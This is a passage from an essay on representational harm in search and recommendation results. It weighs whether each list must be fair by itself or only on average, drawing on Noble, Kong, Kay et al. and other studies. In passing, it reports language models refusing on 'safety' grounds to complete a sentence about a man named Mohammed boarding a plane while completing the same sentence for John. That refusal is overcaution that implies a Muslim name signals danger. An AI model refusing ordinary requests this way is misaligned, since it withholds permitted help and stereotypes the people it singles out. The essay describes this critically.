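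Search companies often attribute biased results to prejudice in society, so Urman and Makhortykh compared Ireland and the United States, which ranked best and worst for equality between men and women among mainly English-speaking countries. The advertisements were skewed towards women in both, and the results in Dublin were much like those in Washington despite Ireland's greater equality. This doesn't refute the companies' explanation, because many of the same dating sites advertised in both countries and may have been aiming at the same customers.

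Google has continued to make corrections. In 2019 the actor Natalie Morales reported that a search for "Latina teen" returned nothing but pornography. According to Reuters' *Google cuts racy results by 30% for searches like 'Latina teenager'* (2022), the company had cut explicit results by 30 per cent over the previous year in searches related to ethnicity, gender and sexual preference. That is an improvement, but the same total could result from very different outcomes. It could mean that every page had somewhat less pornography, or that three pages in ten had none and the other seven hadn't changed, which would leave a teenager who got one of those seven no better off.

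### From Noble's page to recommendation

The harm in Noble's case came from one page returned for one query. Even if Google had answered thousands of other questions about Black girls very well that day, a child who saw this page would still have seen people like her presented as pornography. Someone who typed "Black Girls Rock!" would presumably have found the organisation, but only someone who already knew about it would have typed that. The girl who most needed to find it was more likely to type "black girls". The correction in 2012 came too late for anyone who had searched in 2011 and not looked again.

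Noble explains why such a page matters more for some groups than for others. Powerful people can more easily withstand a bad depiction of their group, because others tend to judge them as individuals. People in marginalised groups are more likely to be judged by what others believe about their group, and they have less money and influence to get the page changed.

Noble wrote about search, and recommendation researchers extended her point to lists that users receive without typing a query. Ekstrand and colleagues, who draw on her study, apply similar reasoning to news recommendation, where a service might cover issues affecting city residents well and those affecting rural residents badly. They also suspect that information subjects need a requirement that applies to each list, a claim that is not in Noble's book. In their judgement, which they don't test, alternating between diverse and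 non-diverse lists might be acceptable for providers but does "not necessarily" achieve the goal for information subjects.

A bad list is also harder to discover in a recommender. Noble's students, or any journalist or Google employee, could type the same two words and see much the same page. A personalised feed has no query to repeat, and its reader may never have shown any interest in the group it demeans. A feed could show a list as bad as the 2011 page to one person, once, and nobody else would be able to save a copy.

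## The argument that each list must be acceptable by itself

The idea that information subjects may need a requirement on each list comes from two short passages by Ekstrand and colleagues, who hedge it both times. In one, they compare subjects with providers and write that for subjects "it may be even more important that individual lists be diverse". In the other, they write that alternating between diverse and non-diverse lists is "not necessarily" good enough, so it may be enough in some cases.

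The other passage gives a reason. Suppose a search engine misrepresents how many chief executives are women. The company could correct the overall share by mixing all-male pages with an occasional page that shows too many women. But the pages go to different people, so the mixture doesn't prevent the harm. In such a case, Ekstrand and colleagues would look at the worst list, or at least at how the lists vary, instead of or alongside the average.

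*Multi-agent Social Choice for Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation* (Burke, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from news recommendation, which *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* (Aird, Farastu and colleagues, 2023) repeats. Fairness might require a balance of city and country stories over time, but a range of views in each day's headlines, so one system may need two definitions of fairness. Neither paper explains why regional balance can be reached over several days while a range of views is needed every day, but the reason may be whether readers can catch up later. A reader who gets city stories on Monday and country stories on Tuesday has still heard about both. But if they read only the employer's side on the first day of a strike, they may have made up their mind before the union's side appears, or may never come back to the story.

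### Two requirements and ten readers

Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the share of women in each of n lists, and let t be the target share. The aggregate requirement is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n ≥ t

and the per-list requirement is

s₁ ≥ t, s₂ ≥ t, …, sₙ ≥ t

which is the same as saying that the smallest of the shares must be at least t. Lists that meet the per-list requirement always meet the aggregate one too, but the reverse isn't true.

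Suppose ten people search for "CEO", each sees ten pictures, and the target is 30 per cent women. System X shows no women to five of the people and six women to each of the other five. System Y shows three women to everyone. Both systems show 30 women in 100 pictures, so both meet the aggregate requirement, but only Y meets the per-list requirement.

How much harm X does depends on how one scores a single list. The signed gap, t − s, is 0.3 for a list with no women and −0.3 for a list with six, so the gaps cancel and X's average harm is zero. The shortfall is t − s when the share of women is below the target and zero otherwise. By that score, the five all-male lists still get 0.3 each, the others get zero, and the average harm is 0.15.

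| Harm of one list | Average for X | Average for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap from the target | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfall only | 0.15 | 0 |
| Distance from the target in either direction | 0.30 | 0 |

All three scores are averages, so the argument can't be that averaging is wrong in itself. The dispute is only about whether a surplus counts as negative harm. The last row is for people who care only about accuracy. They consider a page with six women as wrong as a page with none, so for them a surplus adds to the harm.

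A page with six women might encourage a girl who had never thought of running a company, and the signed gap counts that benefit, as somebody who judges a system by its total good minus its total harm would want. But using the signed gap means assuming that three extra women do exactly as much good as three missing women do harm. This factual assumption could easily be false if three women are already enough to show a reader that women run companies. Using the signed gap also means making the moral assumption that a benefit to one reader makes up for a harm to another. If either assumption is wrong, X's average of zero means very little.

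The argument against letting a surplus in some lists make up for harm in others has four premises: the harm occurs when a person reads a list, nobody reads the average of the lists, a surplus elsewhere doesn't reach the people harmed, and respect isn't something people are owed in shares. Ekstrand and colleagues state only part of this argument, and some of the premises are stronger than others.

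### When the harm occurs

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of when representational harm happens. Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed, treats speaking as a way of doing things. It distinguishes the words of an utterance from its purpose and its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question about ability, but its purpose is to make a request, and its effect may be that somebody passes the salt.

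Corvi and colleagues apply this to text from generative language systems. They classify stereotyping, demeaning and erasure by what the text does as an utterance, and they treat the harm as one of its effects, the further entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy such as one of race or gender. In their view, this entrenchment happens as soon as the system produces the text, while people's beliefs or feelings may change then or later. Since a language system has no intentions, the meaning of its output depends on how a human reader interprets it.

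If this is right, each harmful output does its own harm, and showing somebody else a better one later can't undo it. A rival view, which Corvi and colleagues attribute to Jennifer Chien and David Danks, defines representational harm by its effects on people's minds. On that view, a list doesn't harm a reader it doesn't affect, but the harm that does occur still reaches people through particular lists.

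The theory fits some lists better than others. Corvi and colleagues limit it to language, and to single occurrences of harmful behaviour instead of distributions, although they expect that it could be adapted. The theory easily covers a page of results with insults about a group, like the one in Noble's study, because the insults are written on the page. A page of ten male executives contains no statement about women. The closest match in Corvi and colleagues' classification is a form of erasure, with the example "I've never met any [characteristic] [social group]". An all-male page might affect a student much like a teacher's remark that they had never met a woman who ran a company, although the student may not draw the same conclusion from ten pictures as from a teacher's years of experience. The premise is therefore more secure for lists with demeaning content than for lists that are only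 lopsided.

### Who receives the surplus

Nobody sees the average across lists. Most people see only their own results, though a few come close to seeing the average, such as students in a class who compare their screens. Providers are different because their totals have consequences. For example, a musician's royalties depend on total plays from thousands of lists. No similar process combines ten strangers' search results and gives each of them the average.

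Whether a surplus reaches the people harmed depends on who they are. If they are the readers, it doesn't. Ekstrand and colleagues give a medical example, in which a doctor looks up current research on a patient's condition and the studies returned include nobody like the patient in the ways that matter medically. The doctor may lack the information needed to choose the best treatment. Another doctor may get an excellent set of studies the next day, but this doesn't help the first patient. (The harm here is to someone's medical care rather than to a group's image, so depiction isn't the only reason to care about individual lists.)

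However, the people harmed are often not the readers. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which proposes a way to measure gender stereotypes in search results, observes that representational harms in search engines typically concern information subjects, the people the results are about. Women are the subjects of all ten of X's lists, so a defender of offsetting could say that the surplus reaches the group that suffered the shortfall. On this view, women as a group are no worse off, because five readers come away with too low an idea of women's place in business and five with a higher one.

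But suppose the ten readers are managers, each about to decide whether to promote a different woman. Even if the better and worse opinions balance exactly, five women have a manager who thinks less of them than before, and they gain nothing from the other five managers' higher opinions. The group's average stays the same only because some women's gains offset other women's losses, which can also happen when a site balances exposure by group. The defence works better if the same woman deals with all ten managers over her career, because she might then benefit from some of the lists that showed a surplus. So a surplus will sometimes improve the later treatment of the people harmed, but whether it does in a given case is an empirical question.

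### Why respect doesn't come in shares

The remaining premise is meant to cover the harm that doesn't depend on later treatment. It belongs to a philosophical debate about what equality requires. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) contrasts two answers. Distributive equality is about whether people get equal amounts of something, such as money or opportunity. Relational equality, which Kong takes mainly from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, is about whether people treat one another as equals or as superiors and inferiors.

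Anderson describes three kinds of hierarchy that violate relational equality. In a hierarchy of esteem, public stereotypes mark some groups as deserving contempt. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give some groups' interests more weight than others'. In a hierarchy of domination, some people hold unaccountable power over others. Kong argues that stereotyping and demeaning a group reinforce hierarchies of esteem, while erasing a group mainly reinforces hierarchies of standing.

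Kong then considers the objection that respect could be treated as another good and given to every group in equal amounts. Negative stereotypes would be a burden, and fairness would mean spreading it evenly. One reply, from Anderson, is that esteem and standing are relations between people, so nobody can hold a separate portion of them. Another, from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, is that self-respect and opportunity are matters of what people can do rather than what they have. Kong adds that anyone explaining why respect should be equal will have to say that people are moral equals, which is the relational principle.

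In one of Kong's examples, an image generator often shows poor-looking South Asian women when asked for pictures of people shoplifting groceries. Replacing them with wealthy-looking white men would spread the burden, but Kong thinks it would do little to improve the portrayal of South Asian women. Similarly, if half of a search engine's pages were insulting to women and the other half to men, the burden would be equal, but both groups would still be insulted.

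This doesn't quite prove the premise that the per-list argument needs. Kong argues against sharing out bad portrayals between groups, and doesn't discuss whether a good list can cancel a bad one. Disrespect might also still be countable even though respect can't be divided, since two insults are usually worse than one. The argument also needs the claim that extra esteem in one place doesn't cancel contempt in another. Most people accept this in ordinary life. For example, a shopkeeper who insults one customer and flatters the next hasn't treated customers respectfully on average.

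One can accept relational equality and still care about distribution. Kong follows the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argued that justice requires both redistribution and recognition, and that neither can replace the other. Kong's example is a lawsuit in which LGBTQ video makers accused YouTube of flagging their safe videos as adult content, which cost them advertising income. If the accusation is true, YouTube could repay the income with interest, but that would not undo the suggestion that ordinary gay and lesbian lives are unsuitable for children.

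Relational equality also limits how much a single list can matter by itself. The hierarchies Anderson describes are durable and systematic, and an isolated act of unfairness towards somebody with green eyes doesn't create one. So a page with no green-eyed executives harms nobody, but a page with no women may, because it adds to a pattern that already exists. Kong holds that a model has caused representational harm as soon as it stereotypes, demeans or erases a group, but this doesn't establish how serious the harm is.

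System Y may also be harmful. Kong, drawing on the philosopher Erin Beeghly, argues that even accurate stereotypes can be harmful because they help to keep some groups above others. Y's pages match the target of 30 per cent women, but seven of every ten executives on them are men. Y's harm is zero only if 30 per cent was the right target.

### Fewer bad lists or none

The argument might support two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The weaker conclusion is that a good list can't offset a bad one, though a company may still count its bad lists and try to reduce their number. The stronger conclusion is that no bad list is tolerable.

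Suppose that a system Z shows three women to each of nine readers and none to a tenth. Its average shortfall is 0.03, compared with 0.15 for X. Under the weaker conclusion, Z is much better than X and slightly worse than Y. Under the stronger one, X and Z both fail, because a company that replaced X with Z would still be showing one reader an intolerable page.

The premises support only the weaker conclusion. They concern where the harm falls and whether a surplus in other lists removes it, but not how serious the harm is or how much relevance, money or variety a company should give up to prevent it. The stronger conclusion also requires the premise that the harm is too serious to allow, however rarely it occurs and whatever the benefit. That premise is plausible for the pornography that Google returned to girls searching for "black girls", but much less so for a page on which two out of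 ten executives are women.

Chance makes the stronger conclusion even harder to accept if t is simply the group's share of the population. Suppose a search engine fills each of the ten places by an independent draw with a 30 per cent chance of picking a woman. About 2.8 per cent of pages (0.7¹⁰) would have no women, or roughly 28,000 in a million searches. About 38 per cent would have fewer than three women and so miss the target, although the draw is not biased against women. It would be strange to call more than a third of these pages intolerable. A sensible per-list requirement probably needs a threshold for acceptability below the ideal share, and perhaps a separate rule for demeaning content.

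The wording of Ekstrand and colleagues is consistent with both conclusions. Someone who thinks no bad list is tolerable would look at the worst list, while someone who wants fewer bad lists would look at how the lists vary. Aird and colleagues combine the two approaches in an invented example based on Kiva, a non-profit lending site. One of their fairness rules counts how many lists include at least one loan to an African country, and treats the outcome as fully fair only when every list does. A list with three African loans counts no more than a list with one, so extra African loans in one list can't make up for a list with none. The count can still show an improvement from 50 per cent of lists to 90. Another rule in the same example compares the numbers of men and women across all past lists, so an imbalance in one list can be offset by another.

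Ruling out offsetting doesn't settle every comparison, either. If all ten readers see two women, the average shortfall is 0.10. If seven readers see three women and three readers see none, it is 0.09. The second arrangement has a slightly lower average shortfall, but anyone who thinks complete absence is especially harmful will prefer the first.

### When one person reads many lists

Many people object that stereotypes build up over years. Hardly anyone comes to believe that executives are men because of one page, so perhaps we should judge everything that one reader sees together. This is a reasonable objection, because the premise about who receives the surplus doesn't apply when one person sees all the lists. If a student gets X's ten lists over ten days, 30 of the 100 pictures are of women, and the student who saw too few women on Monday sees the extra ones on Tuesday.

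A per-list score can also miss how shortfalls are distributed among readers. Suppose ten readers each get one list a day for ten days. In one system, every reader alternates between lists with no women and lists with six. In a second, personalised system, the same five readers get no women every day and the other five always get six. Both systems have an average shortfall of 0.15 per list, but the second is surely worse, because five people never see a woman executive. Only a comparison of readers' histories would reveal the difference.

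Histories can't fully replace lists. The student may use Monday's page for a presentation that afternoon, or may never run the search again. A single page can also activate stereotypes that the reader already holds. Ekstrand and colleagues cite research from 1987 which found that this can affect how people process and assess information. A recruiter who sees a stereotyped page just before reading applications might be influenced by it, and a balanced page the next day would come too late for those applicants. We would need experiments to know how much one page changes what people think. And if a page is demeaning, showing a better one later doesn't undo the insult.

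Whether each list must be acceptable by itself depends on the harm. A balanced history may be enough when the harm is a gradual distortion of someone's picture of the world, as with city and country stories in the news example. Each list matters by itself when the harm is an insult, or when the reader will act before the next list arrives. A floor for every list can also be too weak to prevent gradual harm. If the floor is two women in ten, a reader could see exactly two in every list for years and end up with a picture in which well under 30 per cent are women, even though every list met the floor. Some services may therefore need a requirement on each reader's history as well as one on each list.

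### Lists too short to show everyone

Phones often show three or four results at a time, too few to include ten groups. Even a target for one group can be impossible to match exactly, because a list can't contain a fraction of a person. If the target is 30 per cent women and each list has five places, women are due one and a half places, so every list needs two. Women then take 40 per cent of all places, so a rule meant to prevent under-representation gives them more than their target share overall.

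Sometimes one item can meet several requirements. The invented Kiva example has six loans and lists of three. A list with a large farming loan to a man in Africa, a health loan to a woman in Central America, and a clothing loan to a woman in the Middle East would cover every region, sector and gender among the six. But the lender in the example has never supported a loan in Africa. The recommender's predicted ratings add up to 1.4 for the lender's three favourites and at most 0.9 for the all-inclusive list, so covering every group would reduce the total by more than a third.

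The objection defeats any rule that every group must appear in every list, but the per-list argument requires only that each list be acceptable, and a missing group is less of a problem when there are few places. In the lottery where each place has a 30 per cent chance of going to a woman, about 34 per cent of three-picture lists would have no women, compared with 2.8 per cent of ten-picture lists. A reader who sees three men therefore has much less reason to conclude that women are rare than one who sees ten. Letting groups take turns may be reasonable for short lists, which is consistent with Ekstrand and colleagues' "not necessarily". Demeaning content is still unacceptable in a short list, since a list of three can leave out an insulting item as easily as a list of ten.

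### When a quota marks people by group

A company that wants every list to pass will be tempted to set a quota, such as three women on every page. One danger is that the quota will ignore context. Kong cites Google's Gemini model, which produced pictures of a Black woman as Pope, an Asian Nazi soldier and an Indigenous Founding Father after Google had increased the diversity of its output. A page of historical popes should show only men, and including a group on a page of Nazi soldiers does not benefit that group. The right target therefore depends on the query, and sometimes there should be no target.

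Enforcing a quota also requires deciding who belongs to which group. Photographs seldom come with reliable labels, so the company has to guess from people's appearance or pay others to guess. Kong warns against reifying social identities, which means treating them as natural and fixed. One of Kong's examples is the airport body scanner, which requires an officer to choose "male" or "female". It often raises an alarm over a nonbinary traveller whichever button the officer presses. Kiva's borrower database had only two gender categories when Aird and colleagues collected their data, so a gender quota based on it could not have accounted for anyone else.

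These are good objections to quotas, but most of them apply equally to aggregate requirements. A company can't find out whether women have 30 per cent of places across a million lists without deciding which pictures show women. A per-list quota is also easier to notice. If every page of engineers shows exactly three women, readers may see the pattern and suspect that the women are there to make up the number. A range would be less conspicuous than a fixed count, and would still exclude pages with no women.

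Deleting offensive material avoids quotas but can also single people out. Kong describes a test in which language models refused, on safety grounds, to complete a sentence that began with Mohammed getting into a plane. When the name was John, they readily completed the sentence with a trip to Hawaii. The refusal contained no insult, but it implied that a Muslim name was a sign of danger. Similarly, a search engine that returned an empty page for "black girls" would have avoided the pornography, but it would also have implied to the girls who searched that nothing about them was worth finding.

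## What one page of results does to its readers

The argument for judging lists one at a time depends on the assumption that a single list can do harm. Suppose a business student searches for "CEO" and gets ten pictures of men. She may come to think that fewer women run companies than actually do. She may feel unwelcome in business, whatever she thinks the numbers are. Or leaving women off the page may wrong them, even if nobody notices.

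Researchers can show people a page of results and ask questions to measure whether it changes their beliefs or makes them feel hurt. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested for both effects in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*. They call measurable changes in people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards a group "pragmatic harms", and the bad feelings people report "experiential harms". Experiments can inform, but not answer, the moral question of whether a page wrongs people who don't react to it.

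### Estimates of who does a job

The University of Washington study of results for "CEO", Kay, Matuszek and Munson's *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), also tested whether such pages change beliefs. The researchers recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them what percentage of the people in various jobs were women. They disguised the purpose by also asking about each job's prestige, growth and usual education. Two weeks later, they invited the same people back and showed them eight pictures for a job they had already rated, with an altered mix of men and women. Participants chose one picture for an imaginary business presentation, then answered the original questions again on the next screen.

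In percentages, the average relationship was roughly

later estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × earlier estimate + 0.07 × women's share of the page

Someone who had first said 30 per cent would say about 31 after a page with no women, 35 after a page that was half women, and 38 after a page of only women. Changing the page from all men to all women would therefore move the estimate by seven percentage points, the most that one page could do. Changing it from no women to six in ten would move the estimate by about four points. Kay and colleagues don't report how many people took part, and they measured the effect only immediately after people saw the page.

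Under the formula, a surplus of women in one list cancels a shortfall in another when readers' estimates are averaged. If five readers see no women and five see six in ten, the first five end up with estimates about two points lower than if they had seen three, and the others about two points higher. The average is the same as if everyone had seen three women, but five readers still have estimates that are too low. The cancellation also depends on the straight line that Kay and colleagues fitted to their data. They didn't test whether the first woman on a page makes more difference than the fifth.

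The effect may have been small because people already knew a lot about these jobs. Official employment figures explained about 72 per cent of the variation in their first estimates. Most voters know much less about who sits in their parliament, and the effect seems to be larger there. *Finding the white male* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2024) reports two online experiments with Google results that showed too few women or non-white politicians. People who saw these results underestimated those groups' share of seats by roughly 10 percentage points.

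Rohrbach and colleagues also examined what such a mistake might lead to. Political scientists call it "strategic discrimination" when voters withhold support from a woman or a Black candidate because they expect other voters to reject the candidate, not because they are prejudiced themselves. A page that makes women in parliament look rare could therefore lose a candidate votes without lowering anyone's opinion of women. The researchers did link lower estimates to a lower opinion of these candidates' chances. This link is less certain than the effect on the estimates, because they could randomly assign pages but not beliefs.

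### Jobs that readers know nothing about

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) removed almost all prior knowledge by choosing four jobs that few Americans have heard of: chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker (wigmaker). In one experiment, 130 people saw a page of pictures for each job. Some pages had nine men for every woman, and others had equal numbers. Google had returned about the same ratios for "person" in countries with high gender inequality, such as Turkey, and low gender inequality, such as Iceland.

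Before seeing any pictures, most participants thought a man was more likely to do each job. Afterwards, they named a woman as more likely in 58 per cent of cases if the page had been balanced, but in only 31 per cent if it had been nine-tenths men. When asked to choose between a man and a woman applying for the job, knowing little about them except what they looked like, participants chose the woman more often after seeing a balanced page.

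Nearly all of this difference came from the balanced pages. The male-dominated pages did not significantly change people's first answers, perhaps because they only confirmed what people already assumed. A one-sided page can still do harm by leaving in place a stereotype that a balanced page would have weakened, but the experiment does not prove that the male-dominated pages made anyone more biased.

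A second experiment, with 137 people, compared pages of nine men to one woman with pages of seven women to three men. This time both kinds of page changed people's answers, and the pages with more women changed them about three times as much. A third experiment, with 128 people, replicated the results and found that participants hired women more often after seeing pages of mostly women.

In these results, a surplus of women on a page had a larger effect than a shortage. This counts against the assumption that the good and the harm are equal, but it helps the case for offsetting. The surplus may not have the larger effect on a reader who already expects to see women. The hiring choices were also imaginary, and participants made them soon after seeing the pictures. A real employer would have the applicants' work histories, which would probably reduce the influence of the page.

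### Twenty-two searches and three days

The evidence for a lasting effect comes from a study that used many pages of results. For *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, of whom 423 finished the task. One group used Google to find pictures of 22 jobs drawn at random from a list of 54, and another used it to find descriptions of such jobs in the news. Both groups uploaded one picture or description for each job. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated the jobs on a scale from −1 for female to 1 for male.

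The picture group's gender associations were 0.06 stronger on average than those of either other group, on a scale that ignores direction and runs from 0 (no association with either gender) to 1 (the strongest possible). Participants who read news descriptions didn't differ significantly from the control group. The picture group's gap was much larger for some jobs. With direction included, participants rated "model" at −0.32 after reading about it and −0.62 after looking for pictures.

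Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how much faster people are at pairing women with the liberal arts and men with science than the reverse. Those who had searched for pictures showed more bias than the control group, immediately and three days later. Their immediate scores did not differ significantly from those of people who had read descriptions. Guilbeault and colleagues call the test results only suggestive, because researchers dispute the test's reliability and the scores varied more between their two studies than people's direct ratings did.

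The study is good evidence that searching for pictures strengthens the association between jobs and gender. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a single list, because the three-day effect followed 22 searches. The study also compares pictures with text, while the argument about single lists requires comparing one-sided pages with mixed ones. Pictures nearly always show a person's apparent gender, but a news report can describe an engineer without mentioning it, so even a balanced page of pictures might make readers think more about gender than a page of text would.

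### When beliefs stay the same

Wang and colleagues expected to find changed beliefs too, but didn't. They showed 600 people, half of them women, a page of search results from an imaginary phone photo album. In one version, the search was for "oven". Five of the eight pictures contained an oven, and the other three were mistakes, all showing women. A second version replaced these three with mistaken pictures of men. A third showed the same pictures as the first, but as results for "bowl", which people don't associate with either gender. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a hair dryer and a toothbrush.

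Participants wrote a few sentences about the page, so they must have looked at it with some care. They then wrote tags and captions for new pictures, a task that people like them often do to train AI systems. After looking at the page again, they estimated whether men or women used the object more and who was more often the homemaker. They also rated women's warmth and competence, reported their feelings towards women and answered questions about sexist attitudes. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Wang and colleagues found no significant differences in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour between people who saw the stereotyped mistakes and those who did not.

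This doesn't necessarily contradict Kay and colleagues. Wang's pages labelled each picture to show whether it contained the object, so participants knew that the pictures of women were mistakes. A page of male executives has nothing to warn readers that the selection is lopsided. Kay and colleagues also asked for a number that readers could more or less take from the page, whereas opinions about women's competence come from a lifetime of experience. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Wang's participants didn't change their estimates of who uses ovens either.

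The effects might also have been too small to detect with about 200 people per version. Wang and colleagues think such changes are too diffuse and long-term to show up after one page, and that researchers would have to follow people over time. If they are right, the per-list argument is somewhat weaker for changed beliefs, because a reader's history would matter more than any one page.

The experiments show that one page of results can shift a reader's factual guess, probably more when the reader knows little about the subject. They are much weaker evidence that one page changes how people feel about women in general.

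### Felt injury

The evidence that people feel harmed is more consistent. Wang and colleagues asked another 100 people to rate how personally harmful different mistakes were, from 0 for "not at all" to 9 for "extremely". They repeated this with 300 people, a wider range of objects and more specific questions about feeling upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. Some mistakes reinforced a stereotype, such as finding a skirt in a picture of a woman who wasn't wearing one. Others violated a stereotype, such as finding a skirt in a picture of a man, and a third set involved neutral objects such as toothbrushes. The table shows how much more harmful people rated the mistakes that reinforced a stereotype. Negative numbers mean less harmful.

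| Stereotype-reinforcing mistakes compared with | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mistakes, 100 people | 1.06 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Neutral mistakes, 300 people | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Stereotype-violating mistakes, 100 people | 0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Stereotype-violating mistakes, 300 people | 0.25 | −0.34 |

Women consistently found the stereotyped mistakes worse than neutral ones, by up to about one point on a ten-point scale. The differences are modest, and the method may have enlarged them, because each person rated several kinds of mistake and could easily compare them. Wang and colleagues liken the experience to reading about an AI system's errors in the news or noticing a pattern oneself. Someone who comes across a single mistake while looking for a photograph might feel less, or might not notice it. The ratings also don't show how long the feeling lasts.

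Men's reactions make it harder to measure harm by how hurt people feel. In the larger study, men were more bothered by mistakes that violated stereotypes, especially mistakes about things people wear, such as finding lipstick on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and argue that designers should give these reactions less weight. That seems reasonable, but it means a company can't simply add up its users' complaints. It has to decide which complaints count, so it needs some idea of what is wrong with a page beyond people disliking it.

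A page without any mistakes can also make people feel unwelcome. In *An Image of Society* (2021), Danaë Metaxa and colleagues first compared Google's image results with the American workforce. In a job where half the workers were women, 42 per cent of the people pictured were women, and in a job where 22 per cent were people of colour, 16 per cent of those pictured were. The researchers then showed people results with different proportions of each group and asked what they thought of the job and how much they felt they would belong in it. Their answers depended on both the proportions and their own gender and race. In an interview with Stanford's AI institute, *Danaë Metaxa* (2021), Metaxa said the main pattern was that women and people of colour were more likely to feel alienated when the pictures showed too few people like them.

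An earlier experiment by Metaxa and colleagues (2018) suggests that one page can be enough to affect its readers. They made two web pages for an introductory computer science course, with the same content but either a masculine or a neutral design. Young women who saw the masculine page felt less that they belonged, were less interested in the course and in computer science, and worried more about how others would see their gender. Young men showed no similar effect. The experiment tested a course page, so it doesn't show that a list of results has the same effect.

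These findings may matter more to the per-list argument than the small shifts in estimates, because a student who loses interest in a course after seeing one page may never see the page that would have restored it. But the experiments recorded interest rather than enrolment, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Wrongs that nobody notices

Corvi et al. and Kong could still call a demeaning page harmful even if all these experiments had found no effect. Finding an effect wouldn't prove their view either, since men's dislike of lipstick on other men doesn't show that anyone wronged them.

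Experiments can help answer the narrower question of what a page means to the people who see it. Corvi and colleagues tie meaning to readers' interpretation, so it matters whether readers recognise a supposed stereotype. Wang and colleagues asked 80 Americans whether other Americans associated everyday objects with men or women. Each person judged some of the 80 objects. Only 13 objects had a stereotype that more than half of the people asked about them recognised, such as handbags with women and trucks with men, and 18 had none that anyone recognised. Earlier researchers had counted it as a stereotype when a program wrongly found keyboards in pictures of men, but none of the 15 people asked about keyboards reported an association with men.

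A majority vote can't completely settle what a page means. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that counting only the stereotypes most people recognise favours the majority's view, and a minority may recognise an insult that others miss. *Representativeness and face-ism* also cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender-biased results. If a page wronged women only when its readers noticed the bias, it would wrong them less the more sexist its readers were, which is hard to believe.

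Readers' satisfaction is a poor guide for a similar reason. In another part of their study, Kay and colleagues asked people to rate how well pages of pictures matched a job. People preferred pages that showed more of whichever gender dominated the job. A search company that relied on its users' ratings would therefore tend to choose the more stereotyped page.

The kind of pornographic page that Noble found is the clearest candidate for something that is wrong however readers react. The experiments tested milder material, varying how many people of each group appeared, whether readers saw pictures or text, or which objects a program had mistaken. They therefore provide little evidence about demeaning content, and researchers would have good ethical reasons not to show such a page to children to test its effects.

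### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares alternating one-sided lists with mixed lists that have the same total. That comparison would show whether a later surplus repairs the effect of an earlier shortfall on the same reader. Kay and colleagues showed each person only one page per job, because people who saw several very different pages for the same job might have realised that the pages had been manipulated.

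A suitable experiment could show each participant one page of ten pictures a day for ten days, all for the same unfamiliar job. The researchers could present the pages as results from different dates to make the changes less suspicious, and explain the deception afterwards. They would randomly assign participants to four groups.

| Group | Women on each page | Women each reader sees in total |
|---|---|---|
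| Mixed | Three every day | 30 of 100 |
| Alternating | None one day, six the next | 30 of 100 |
| Divided | None every day for half the readers, six every day for the others | 0 or 60 of 100 |
| Control | Pictures of objects instead of people | None |

Half of the alternating group would start with a page of only men and half with a page that had six women, so that the order didn't determine the result. The main outcome would be whether participants chose a man or an equally qualified woman for the job. Each participant would choose once straight after a page, on a randomly chosen day, and again three days after the last page, with different applicants. Both times, they would also estimate what share of people in the job are women and say how much they felt that people like them belonged in it.

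The choices on the random day would test whether a single list affects what people choose. If people in the alternating group chose the woman less often after a page with no women than people in the mixed group did, that page had an effect even though the reader's total would end up fair. The researchers would compare this loss with any gain after the pages with six women. If the loss were larger, alternating would be worse than mixing even on average. If the two were equal, they would cancel out, and neither would appear in the average.

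Participants' choices three days after the last page would test the claim that a balanced history is enough. If the mixed and alternating groups gave the same answers by then, the experiment would have detected no lasting distortion from alternating lists. The researchers would have to compare the two halves of the divided group, which represents a personalised system that always gives the shortfall to the same people.

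Such an experiment would need many participants if its effects were as small as those Kay and colleagues found. On their figures, a page with no women would lower people's estimates by about two percentage points compared with a page that had three. If those estimates had a standard deviation of 15 points, roughly 800 people would have to see each kind of page for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Unfamiliar jobs would probably produce larger effects and so require fewer people, but we would then learn less about searches like "CEO", where readers already have firm expectations.

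## Stereotypes that appear only when lists are compared

The harmful faults described so far, such as pornography or a row of ten men, can be found by looking at a single list. But a recommender can also stereotype its users by giving them different lists because of their group. In that case, there may be nothing wrong with any list by itself.

### A hundred boys and a hundred girls

Suppose a toy shop's website recommends ten toys to each child. A hundred boys each see four science toys, such as microscopes and chemistry sets, and a hundred girls see none. A girl's list might have dolls, craft kits, board games and a scooter, which many girls would like and none of which insults girls. Science toys fill 400 of the 2,000 places, or 20 per cent, which may be what the shop wanted. Only someone who sorts the lists by gender will find that science toys fill 40 per cent of the boys' places and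 none of the girls'.

A second shop shows four science toys to 50 boys and 50 girls, and none to the other 100 children. If the lists are otherwise the same, the two shops have shown the same 200 lists and differ only in who got them. Any check that looks only at the content of each list, however good, must therefore give both shops the same result, and so must any average over all the lists.

A minimum for every list would help a little. If each list had to include two science toys, all the girls' lists in the first shop would fail. But a shop that showed two to every girl and four to every boy would pass. Somebody would also have to think of setting a minimum for science toys, and the boys' and girls' lists might differ in something that had no minimum, such as price.

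Comparing group averages doesn't fully solve the problem either, because differences within a group can also offset each other. Girls could average four science toys, the same as boys, even if half the girls never saw one.

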